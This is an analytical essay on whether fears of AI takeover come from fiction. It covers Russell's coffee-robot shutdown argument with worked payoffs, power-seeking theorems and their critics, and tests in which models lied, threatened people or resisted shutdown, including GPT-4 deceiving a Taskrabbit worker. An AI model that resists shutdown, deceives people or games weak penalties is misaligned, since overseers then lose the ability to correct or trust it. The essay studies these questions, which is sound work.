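Some arguments of this kind are good. Suppose a hiker believes a lake is 90 metres deep because a sign on the shore gives that figure. A former park ranger then admits that the staff invented the number to fill a blank space on the sign. The lake may still be 90 metres deep, but the hiker should stop believing the figure because the sign would have shown it whatever the depth.

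The same reasoning becomes the genetic fallacy when someone rejects a claim because of its origin and ignores the other evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are not a reliable guide to chemistry, but other chemists tested the structure and it explained how benzene behaves, so rejecting it because it came from a daydream would have been a mistake.

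These cases differ on the third premise, because the hiker had only the sign while chemists had experiments. The debunking argument works against someone who, like the hiker, has no other evidence and knows nothing about AI except the plot of *The Terminator*. Carlsmith gives reasons for each of his six premises, so a critic has to show that those reasons are bad, and a critic who does so no longer needs the theory about films.

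Bender and Hanna defend the third premise directly. They write that the evidence for the pessimists' scenarios is thin, or "even nonexistent". People can check this claim by testing machines.

Debunking is more effective against testimony than against arguments. When Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction, he was asking people to rely on his judgement, so anything that might have distorted it matters. Laypeople who cannot check such a figure may reasonably discount it. The same applies to sceptics' testimony. LeCun was working for Facebook when he and Zador dismissed the danger of a takeover, and a company developing AI has an interest in reassuring people about it. LeCun's job does not refute his point about elephants, just as Hubinger's job does not refute Carlsmith's argument.

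### Whether the stories or the warnings came first

The first premise is partly a claim about history. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, credits HAL with giving the public the idea of uncontrollable machines in 1968. Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, considers *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) major sources of the fear in the West. He contrasts this fear with a calmer attitude in Asia, but gives no survey figures to support the contrast. He also misreports *WarGames*, saying the computer concludes that the winning move is mutual annihilation. In the film, it learns that the only winning move is not to play.

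The idea is at least a century older than these films. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler had read *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He argued that machines, with humans improving them, were developing much faster than animals or plants, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter was at least half a joke, but its reasoning came from biology. He later turned the idea into fiction in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has banned advanced machines.

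The Czech writer Karel Čapek published the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, before any electronic computer existed. In it, a factory makes artificial workers out of a synthetic living material, and they rise up and kill every human but one. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. It is largely about industrial work, which fits Chiang's theory rather well.

The mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave his warning in a talk in Manchester in 1951. He expected that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way Butler described in *Erewhon*.

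Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published a warning in the journal *Science* in 1960. If people use a machine that they cannot interrupt in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He illustrated this with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. His evidence, however, came from computing. A draughts program had already learned to beat the man who wrote it, and Wiener thought machines might act too fast for people to correct them. Sceptics also quote Wiener. The introduction to Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* cites Wiener's remark that the danger to society comes from what people make of the machine.

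Five years later I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made the argument now called the intelligence explosion. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that was better than any human at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could design better ones still. In Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI*, John Browne, a former head of BP, quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

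Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name names him among the scientists whose discoveries led to HAL. So at least one famous film drew on advice from a man who had already published a technical warning.

Fiction and science influenced each other. A joke about Darwin became the novel *Erewhon*, Turing cited it, and his colleague helped to make the film that LeCun and Zador blame. But Turing's argument does not depend on *Erewhon*, and Wiener's does not depend on the broom. Browne doubts that anyone will build a machine with general intelligence, but he claims only that fiction has reinforced the fear. That fits the dates better than the claim that fiction created it. The dates also count against industry publicity as the original source, since none of the early writers had an AI product to sell.

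### Whether films change what people believe about AI

Most people have seen films about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 American poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of the AI films listed. In another survey it cites, 58% got information about AI from films, television and social media. But that question didn't separate films from the other two sources, and people who see a film don't necessarily believe it.

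In the most useful study, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 56 people, about 3%, mentioned the end of the world or a takeover.

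Brewer and colleagues then tested whether watching science fiction predicted a change in support for AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 4. After they adjusted for other differences between people, each step up in how often someone watched was associated with a change of 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Each step up in following technology news was associated with an increase of 0.10 points. Among people who followed this news regularly, science fiction fans had a predicted score of 2.89, compared with 2.30 for people who did not watch the genre, which is the opposite of what the film theory would suggest. But fans who often talked about technology became less favourable to AI.

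In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans directly about AI takeover for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), and 228 of them, or 19%, believed that AI could take over the world. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to believe this than anyone else.

Of the people who thought that films and games portrayed AI realistically, 24% expected a takeover, somewhat more than the 19% among those who found the portrayals unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this link as statistically significant, but with 455 people in one group and 175 in the other, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Even if the link is real, the expectation might have come first, since someone who already expects a takeover will find *The Terminator* more realistic. The people who found the portrayals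 realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future.

Experiments can separate cause from effect better than surveys. In an experiment described in Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They called the weapons "killer robots" for some respondents and asked half the sample about science fiction films first. Neither the label nor the film questions had a significant effect overall. People who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, and being asked about the films first strengthened their opposition. Their summary of the experiment gives no effect sizes. A person can also oppose armed robots without expecting any machine to rebel.

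Brewer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people saw pictures of AI alongside a text about its promise or its dangers. Support was lowest when the text about dangers came with menacing pictures, including Skynet, and highest when the hopeful text came with friendly robots. This suggests that a film image can strengthen a message people are already receiving.

Other research is less direct. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports a preliminary finding that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. Fiction can therefore change opinions, though these experiments were not about AI. A Hungarian review of research published up to 2025,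 *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that the effects of science fiction are complex and depend heavily on context.

This evidence is thin, and it does not favour the simple claim that films frighten the public. The two large surveys date from 2020, before most people had talked to a chatbot, and neither measured what people believed before they saw their first robot film. They also studied the public, but the debunking argument needs to explain the beliefs of researchers such as Hinton and Hubinger. In an essay reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *There Is No A.I*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as almost a religious mythology in tech culture. That may well be true, but it is an insider's observation and is not based on a survey.

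### What people who warn about AI say about fiction

Some of the best-known pessimists have also complained about science fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book with Soares, published an essay in 2007 on what he called the logical fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argued that an author chooses events because they make a good story, so a film is not even a biased sample of what might happen.

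Bostrom described a related problem in 2002, which he called "good-story bias". He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Such a film would be dull, but the event might be more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat robots. If people judge how likely a future is by how familiar it seems from films, they will expect drama and underestimate dull disasters. On this view, science fiction can make people worry too little, because its heroes usually get a chance to fight back.

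These warnings show that Yudkowsky and Bostrom knew about the problem, but not that either man escaped it, and pessimists still tell stories. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares contains a fictional account of a takeover, and *AI 2027* is written as a narrative. James Ball (2025) reviewed the book in *The end is nigh* for The Spectator, which introduced the book as a blend that included "third-rate sci-fi". A detailed story makes an abstract danger easier to follow, but it also tends to make the danger seem more probable, even though every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

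In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, said that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Ng thought this fear could lead to licensing rules that would crush innovation. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, and that this did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports both statements.

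Hinton's departure is good evidence that he was not speaking for his employer, and Coxon also gave up a job. But these departures do little to answer Serazio, who thinks a warning helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to. By his reasoning, though, a correct warning would sell AI just as well as a false one. That is a reason to give little weight to what the companies say about danger, and to look for evidence that does not depend on their word.

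### Stories about obedient machines

Fiction also contains plenty of friendly machines, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars* and Data in *Star Trek*, so if stories can make people too afraid of AI, they can make them too trusting as well. When Nader and colleagues asked people what images they associated with AI in entertainment, 647 respondents chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots.

Sceptics also draw on science fiction. LeCun and Zador cite Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, to support their case. But Asimov invented the law for stories, and many of those stories are about how his laws go wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place. Its instructions to obey and to protect itself balance exactly, so it runs in circles while the two men who need the chemical wait.

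Pinker also uses a film to reassure readers that the physical world would get in the way of a digital apocalypse. He points out that when HAL "gets uppity", the astronaut Dave disables it with a screwdriver, though Dave does so only after HAL has killed everyone else on board.

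## The reply that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

Researchers who worry about an AI takeover argue that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and gain resources, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In fiction, HAL has a similar reason for refusing to let Dave back into the spaceship. It shows no hatred of Dave and no wish to rule anyone, but it considers the mission too important for him to jeopardise. If the researchers are right, AI could be dangerous even if LeCun and Zador are correct about elephants and testosterone.

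### The same steps towards different goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in a 2008 paper called "The Basic AI Drives". He used the example of a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special care, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing these things would help it play more and better chess. By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them.

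Bostrom refined the argument in 2012, using a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. For a student who wants to be a surgeon, passing chemistry is an instrumental goal. Most instrumental goals help with only a few final goals, and passing chemistry is of little use to a violinist. But Bostrom argued, in what is called the instrumental convergence thesis, that some would help with a very wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list included survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

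Alexander Turner, who worked on the idea as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, compares three imaginary machines in his essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. One has the goal of making paperclips, another of making a webcam show blue pixels, and the third of making people look happy. All three will do better at their goals if nobody shuts them down and they have more computing power.

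They will also do better if nobody changes their goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the example of a paperclip maker. If engineers reprogram it to minimise the number of paperclips, the world will probably end up with fewer of them, so the machine's present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Tarsney suggests that most items on such lists are forms of power, since an agent that is running, well informed and well supplied can do more than one that isn't.

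### The coffee robot

LeCun, Russell and others debated the argument publicly in 2019, when LeCun posted his article with Zador online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell asked the others to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell wrote that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off, and that the robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" to do so.

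Suppose that delivering the coffee has a value of 1 to the robot and failing has a value of 0. The person will switch the robot off with probability 0.05 before it arrives. Disabling the person removes this risk but reduces the value of the outcome by c, the total penalty the robot's objective assigns to the act.

- If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.
- If it disables the person, it gets 1 − c.

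The robot scores higher by disabling the person whenever 1 − c is more than 0.95, or c is below 0.05. In Russell's example c is zero, so even a one-in-a-million risk is enough to make disabling the person the better option. If the designers set the penalty c at 10, disabling the person scores −9 and the robot leaves the person alone.

Russell is right that self-protection can follow from a goal as harmless as fetching coffee, so designers can't rule it out just by leaving out a survival instinct. LeCun is also right that a suitable penalty in the robot's objective prevents the attack. The penalty doesn't have to be large, but the designers have to think of it and the objective has to actually contain it.

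The example also shows how a penalty can fail. Suppose locking the person out of the room lowers the robot's score by only 0.01, and the designers have penalised it only for disabling people. The robot locks the door, because that scores 0.99, which is better than 0.95. The designers can add a penalty for that too, but they then have to think of every other way the robot could keep a person from the switch. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, wrote that there were too many such caveats to add each one explicitly, and that companies would have strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

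Designers could instead reward the robot for being switched off. If it gets 1 either for delivering coffee or for being switched off, it can expect 1 whatever the person does, and it won't interfere if doing so would lower its reward even slightly. But the reward for being switched off has to match the value of the task. If the robot gets 2 for being switched off, it has a reason to spill coffee on the person until somebody switches it off.

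### LeCun's and Zador's answers

LeCun first answered that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so anyone can then turn it off. That is true of a robot with one short errand, but it doesn't protect anyone who gets in the robot's way during the errand, and many useful jobs have no clear end. Elliot Olds, who began the exchange, had given the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

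A longer job also gives the robot more reason to avoid being switched off. If it is going to deliver 1,000 cups and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off before the first, it stands to lose 50 cups on average. A penalty of 1 was enough to deter the robot with a single cup, but the robot with 1,000 will disable the person unless the penalty for doing so is above 50.

LeCun also argued that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody builds them. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the discussion, agreed that a coffee machine able to kill should also understand that coffee isn't worth a life. She added that giving machines such values was still a research problem.

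Russell took his counterexample from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and later stopped maximising time spent in the app. Russell replied that Facebook changed its objective because the objective was wrong, and that intelligent people had nevertheless built it into a system that reached billions of users. LeCun regarded the change as evidence that people can correct a machine's objectives, which is part of his case that control will improve. The episode supports both arguments, because Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. It is reassuring about a more capable system only if people could still change that system's objective after noticing a fault.

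Zador questioned whether disabling people would be the best plan. He compared the problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4. The numbers 642 and −638 work, but few people would think of such a strange solution. He also argued that a robot that attacked someone would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people.

The calculation changes if other people might retaliate. If an attack carries a 10% chance that somebody else will stop the robot before it delivers the coffee, the robot can expect only 0.9, which is less than the 0.95 it can expect if it leaves the person alone. So Zador is right that an ordinary robot among watchful people often has a selfish reason to behave, but that reason gets weaker as the robot gets better at avoiding retaliation.

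Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. His reply is fair, since a takeover doesn't require anyone to die.

LeCun's last answer was that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate each other? The coffee example partly supports him. Removing the threat is worth exactly 0.05 to the robot, one-twentieth of what the coffee is worth. But an instrumental goal can be strong when a lot depends on it. Millions of people fill in tax forms every year to stay out of trouble, though few have an inborn desire to do it. The reason orangutans don't seek dominance may be that it wouldn't get them more fruit.

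### Why people sent for coffee do not hoard resources

Hinton told Quanta Magazine in April 2026 that a machine will work out that it needs to survive, a view close to Russell's. Mitchell replied that people sent for coffee don't hoard resources. She called Hinton's argument very old and said it rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

Her observation is correct, and it has at least two explanations. First, hoarding is a bad way to get coffee, because it takes years and makes enemies when there is a café nearby. Even a ruthless agent would skip it if its only task was to get one cup. Second, people care about many things besides the errand, including their friends, their free time and staying out of prison, so the cost c is enormous for them. Neither explanation implies that intelligence rules out instrumental goals. A person sent for coffee still has some, such as crossing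 the road safely and perhaps staying dry.

Mitchell's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that an AI would gather resources without limit than against the claim that it would protect itself. It also gives a reason to expect moderate behaviour from systems that have learned the whole range of human concerns, but less reason to expect it from a system with a huge task and few other concerns.

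She also pointed out that nobody worries about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protecting itself so that it can finish a video. She said people suspect chatbots of such motives because chatbots use language so well. That may explain why many people are suspicious, but Sora is a poor comparison for an agent. It produces a video without choosing a series of actions in the world, so it has no opportunity to protect itself.

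Hinton's version also has a gap, because it gives a reason for the goal of survival to arise but not for it to outweigh everything else. A machine may realise that it has to survive to finish a task and still do little about it. A bus driver also has to survive to finish the route, but will stop the bus if the controller orders it over the radio.

### The theorem about keeping options open

Russell's robot is a single example with a goal he chose. A claim about most goals requires some way of counting them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) offered the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cited LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the view that the worry comes from treating machines as people, and wanted to test that view using pure mathematics.

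They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that learns from rewards. The model consists of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and actions, which lead from one state to another. What happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields the most reward possible.

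Imagine a robot at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor with doors to a library, a garden and a workshop, and it can pick any one but must then stay there. Suppose someone draws a reward between 0 and 1 for each place, independently and at random, and the robot tries to maximise its average reward over the long run.

The robot's best policy is to reach whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is best in one case out of four and going right is best in the other three. Survival isn't part of any reward function, and going right is best more often only because it leads to three of the four final states.

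The result holds for any four different rewards, even if they aren't drawn at random. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 9, 5, 3 and 1 to the four final states. The 9 goes to shutdown in six of these and to one of the rooms in the other 18, so three-quarters of the ways of shuffling the rewards favour staying on. Turner and colleagues used shuffles like these to describe what "most" reward functions do without assuming that any particular goals were likely.

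They also defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and gave it a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R(s) is its reward there, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. V* is the most reward the agent could collect from now on, with later rewards counting for less, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. E is the average over all the reward functions under consideration, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. A robot that has shut down gets only the reward for shutdown, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. A robot in the corridor can choose the best of three random rewards, which is 3/4 on average, so its power is 3/4.

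The tendency to go right also depends on the robot's patience. A robot that cares only about its next step compares shutdown with the corridor itself, and each is better half the time. The tendency appears as the robot gives more weight to later steps.

Adding rooms strengthens the tendency. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case out of a hundred. The paper's larger example is Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one final screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other arrangements. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the real score. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later strengthened some of these results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). For one small environment, the earlier paper had shown that at least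 half the shuffles of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown, and they raised that minimum to three-quarters.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent in the theorem can see everything relevant about its situation, chooses among a finite number of states and always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real agents see only part of the world and make mistakes, and wrote that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

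Gaining power isn't always the best move, even in the model. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second move is best for two-thirds of reward functions. The best move also depends on circumstances. In an example from Turner's essay, someone who has to travel to a random place on Earth will usually start by driving to the nearest airport, but someone who owns a private jet that can take off from anywhere doesn't need to.

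The most important assumption about goals is that all shuffles of the rewards count equally. That makes sense if one knows nothing about the agent, but developers don't choose rewards at random. The paper acknowledges this, adding only that good rewards may be hard to specify.

Turner became much more critical of the work. In May 2023 he added a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the essay beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how it treated rewards. The theorem describes an agent that aims to collect as much reward as it can, but in practice engineers use rewards during training to strengthen some behaviour and weaken other behaviour. A dog trained with biscuits may come to like fetching sticks without making biscuits its main goal. Similarly, a model trained with rewards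 isn't necessarily trying to maximise them.

In the same note, Turner wrote that the 2022 paper treated rewards more realistically and no longer assumed optimal behaviour. It covers agents that people can steer towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the training reward. If people can steer an agent towards any outcome, and most outcomes require it to stay on, then most settings produce an agent that stays on. This approach makes the mathematics apply to more kinds of agent, but people still choose the setting and might choose a safe one.

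### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad makes the most detailed case against using instrumental convergence to predict a takeover. In the paper, from June 2026, he separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

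He thinks the takeover argument needs the third claim, and that its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

The first claim is fairly safe, but it doesn't imply the second. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one at the expense of the rest. Inferring the second claim from the first also assumes that AI systems consistently pursue goals, which other philosophers dispute.

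Getting from the second claim to the third is harder still. Most people seek some money, but few rob banks and hardly any try to rule the world. Thorstad says this is partly because most people don't find world domination appealing, and not only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A country can seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least a little about their people.

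Defenders of the third claim usually reply that an AI's goals may be faulty. Thorstad agrees that some faults are likely, but notes that a system could be misaligned without being dangerous, for example by valuing green tea slightly too highly. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. In the coffee example, the first fault would be a c that is much too low, and the second would be a value in the millions for a cup of coffee.

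Besides the examples of keys and Lego bricks, Thorstad describes a program that was trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and when researchers moved it to new surroundings, it cut down the forest. But he says no known fault of this kind is nearly as severe as the argument requires. He concedes that faulty goals may be hard to detect, and that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

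### Three objections to the theorem

Thorstad thinks some researchers turned to theorems because informal arguments had failed to persuade their critics. He has three objections to the theorem by Turner and colleagues.

The first objection is that the theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown, but the takeover argument must start with a reason to think that agents will try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would then explain why people couldn't stop them. Thorstad adds that an agent with power, as the theorem defines it, is in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity or save the whales.

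This objection is sound, although an agent that resists shutdown would be a serious problem even if it had no wider goals. Russell's coffee robot, for example, would be unacceptable even though it disables only one person.

The second objection is that an absurdly simple trick would remove the danger. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. There it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and there are three rooms elsewhere. If every state gets a random reward, Dreamland contains the best one 97% of the time, so by the theorem's reasoning most agents will enter it.

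Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then anyone worried about AI could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting the 40th sheep and the 41st, and would treat all of Dreamland as one outcome. Thorstad sympathises with that answer, but argues that if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is only one state.

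A defender might reply that only differences an agent could care about should count. The world outside offers different amounts of coffee, money and happiness, while Dreamland offers only sheep. This seems reasonable, but it requires some knowledge of what agents are likely to care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge. Russell's original argument doesn't have this problem. The coffee robot would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because it couldn't deliver coffee in either case.

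The third objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about what it will do. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles in which he is a criminal, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

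A neural network trained on a thousand addition problems can learn to add. Yet nearly all the mathematical functions that give the right answers to those problems get other sums wrong, because nothing constrains their answers elsewhere. Anyone who predicted the result of training by counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems. Training is much more likely to produce some functions than others, and the same may be true of goals.

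This is Thorstad's best objection, but it helps his case only if training tends towards good values. He expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. But a system can learn what people value without valuing it, as the earlier debate about literal-minded machines showed. If training sometimes rewards getting round obstacles, dangerous goals might be more common than they would be if goals were assigned at random. The dispute then depends on how training works and how trained models behave, and counting possible goals can't settle it.

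### What power-seeking can and cannot predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose goals are random and finds that it would be biased towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that keep its desires as they are, and those that give it more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards any of the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

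An agent can be biased against chance without disliking risk. Suppose it can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and that each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, which is less likely to be very high than the value of a single outcome. The toss is therefore the best option in 7 cases out of 24, instead of the 8 it would be if all three options were equally likely to be best.

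Thorstad reports a further argument of Gallow's that disempowering humanity may not keep options open, even though keeping options open sounds close to seeking power. A world without active human beings has fewer agents to deal with, so some possibilities disappear. This loss matters to an agent that wants to trade with people or learn from them, but hardly at all to one that sees them only as an obstacle.

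Even the bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes is open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin (2024) considers two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal. He concludes that neither supports the frightening version of instrumental convergence, and that accepting either one weakens it.

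Tarsney is more sympathetic. In reply to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he tried to find what was right in the idea. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result may be a certain outcome or a gamble with known odds. If one position allows every result that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the additional results let the agent improve its chances whatever it wants, it is practically certain to choose that position, and will even accept some risk to reach it.

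Survival roughly fits this description. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, while a surviving agent can do nothing or do something else. Money and computing power fit less neatly, because Tarsney has to assume that they help with every possible goal. He also admits that real choices rarely offer more of everything. Taking a job in Paris, for example, opens some possibilities and closes others.

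In such cases, the question of which option gives more power may have no answer. Tarsney proves this using two kinds of agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of a favourite outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

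| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Agent that is hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't tell which ability it will choose. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may not help much in predicting what real agents will do.

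Tarsney makes an exception for an agent that could get absolute power, or something close to it. With absolute power it could bring about any outcome for certain, so whatever its goal, no other position could be better. Such an agent would be tempted to seize power unless it was already likely to get nearly everything it wanted, or would lose a lot by trying. In a world where power is spread among many people, companies and machines, the attempt would usually be risky, and even the winner would remain far from absolute power. Tarsney thinks that in such a world his results would be relatively uninformative about how AI systems will behave.

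Like Thorstad, Tarsney leaves open what goals AI systems will have. He says he has given no argument that these goals will be anything like random, and that developers may be able to train away the unwanted tendencies. But he doesn't think people need precise odds to worry, and says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough".

Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would accept anything one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and stop giving way.

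## What tests and incidents show about self-preservation in current models

Counting possible goals can't show what trained models will do, so researchers have tested models in situations where they could misbehave. In these honeypot tests, models have lied, threatened people and kept working after a notice of imminent shutdown. In July 2026, one model also tried to deceive real people during a security test.

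Such behaviour has at least four possible explanations. A model may have a drive to survive. It may be pursuing a task somebody gave it, and staying on matters only because it helps complete that task. It may be playing a role, continuing a scene as a novelist would. Or it may be confused about its instructions or surroundings.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time. A model that wants to survive should resist deletion even if its replacement will do the same task just as well. A model that only pursues its task should accept such a replacement, but should resist threats to the task even when nobody threatens the model. A model that is playing a role should respond to dramatic details even when they make no difference to its task or survival. A confused model should stop resisting once somebody states the instructions and the facts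 clearly.

All four cases can cause harm. An agent that deletes a hospital's records because it misread an order does as much damage as one that deletes them to save itself. But the remedy depends on why the agent did it. Clearer instructions may be enough to correct a confused model, but would do little to stop one that understood its instructions and had other aims.

### GPT-4 and the Taskrabbit worker

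Harari's story about GPT-4 hiring a human comes from a test that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran before OpenAI released the model in 2023. The researchers had planned the hire and chosen GPT-4's false name, Mary Brown. The transcripts quoted by Quanta Magazine show that they also gave it a credit card, used the Taskrabbit website for it and supplied reasoning that included the fact that the worker knew how to solve captchas. Quanta corrected its essay in April 2026 because an earlier version misdescribed how people had guided the model.

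Even granting all this, GPT-4 still lied about having a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine treats the lie as improvisation. The internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with captchas, so if a woman called Mary Brown can't solve one, poor eyesight is a likely reason. The false name makes this role-play explanation plausible. But OpenAI's account of the test adds that GPT-4, when prompted to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The excuse also helped it finish its task.

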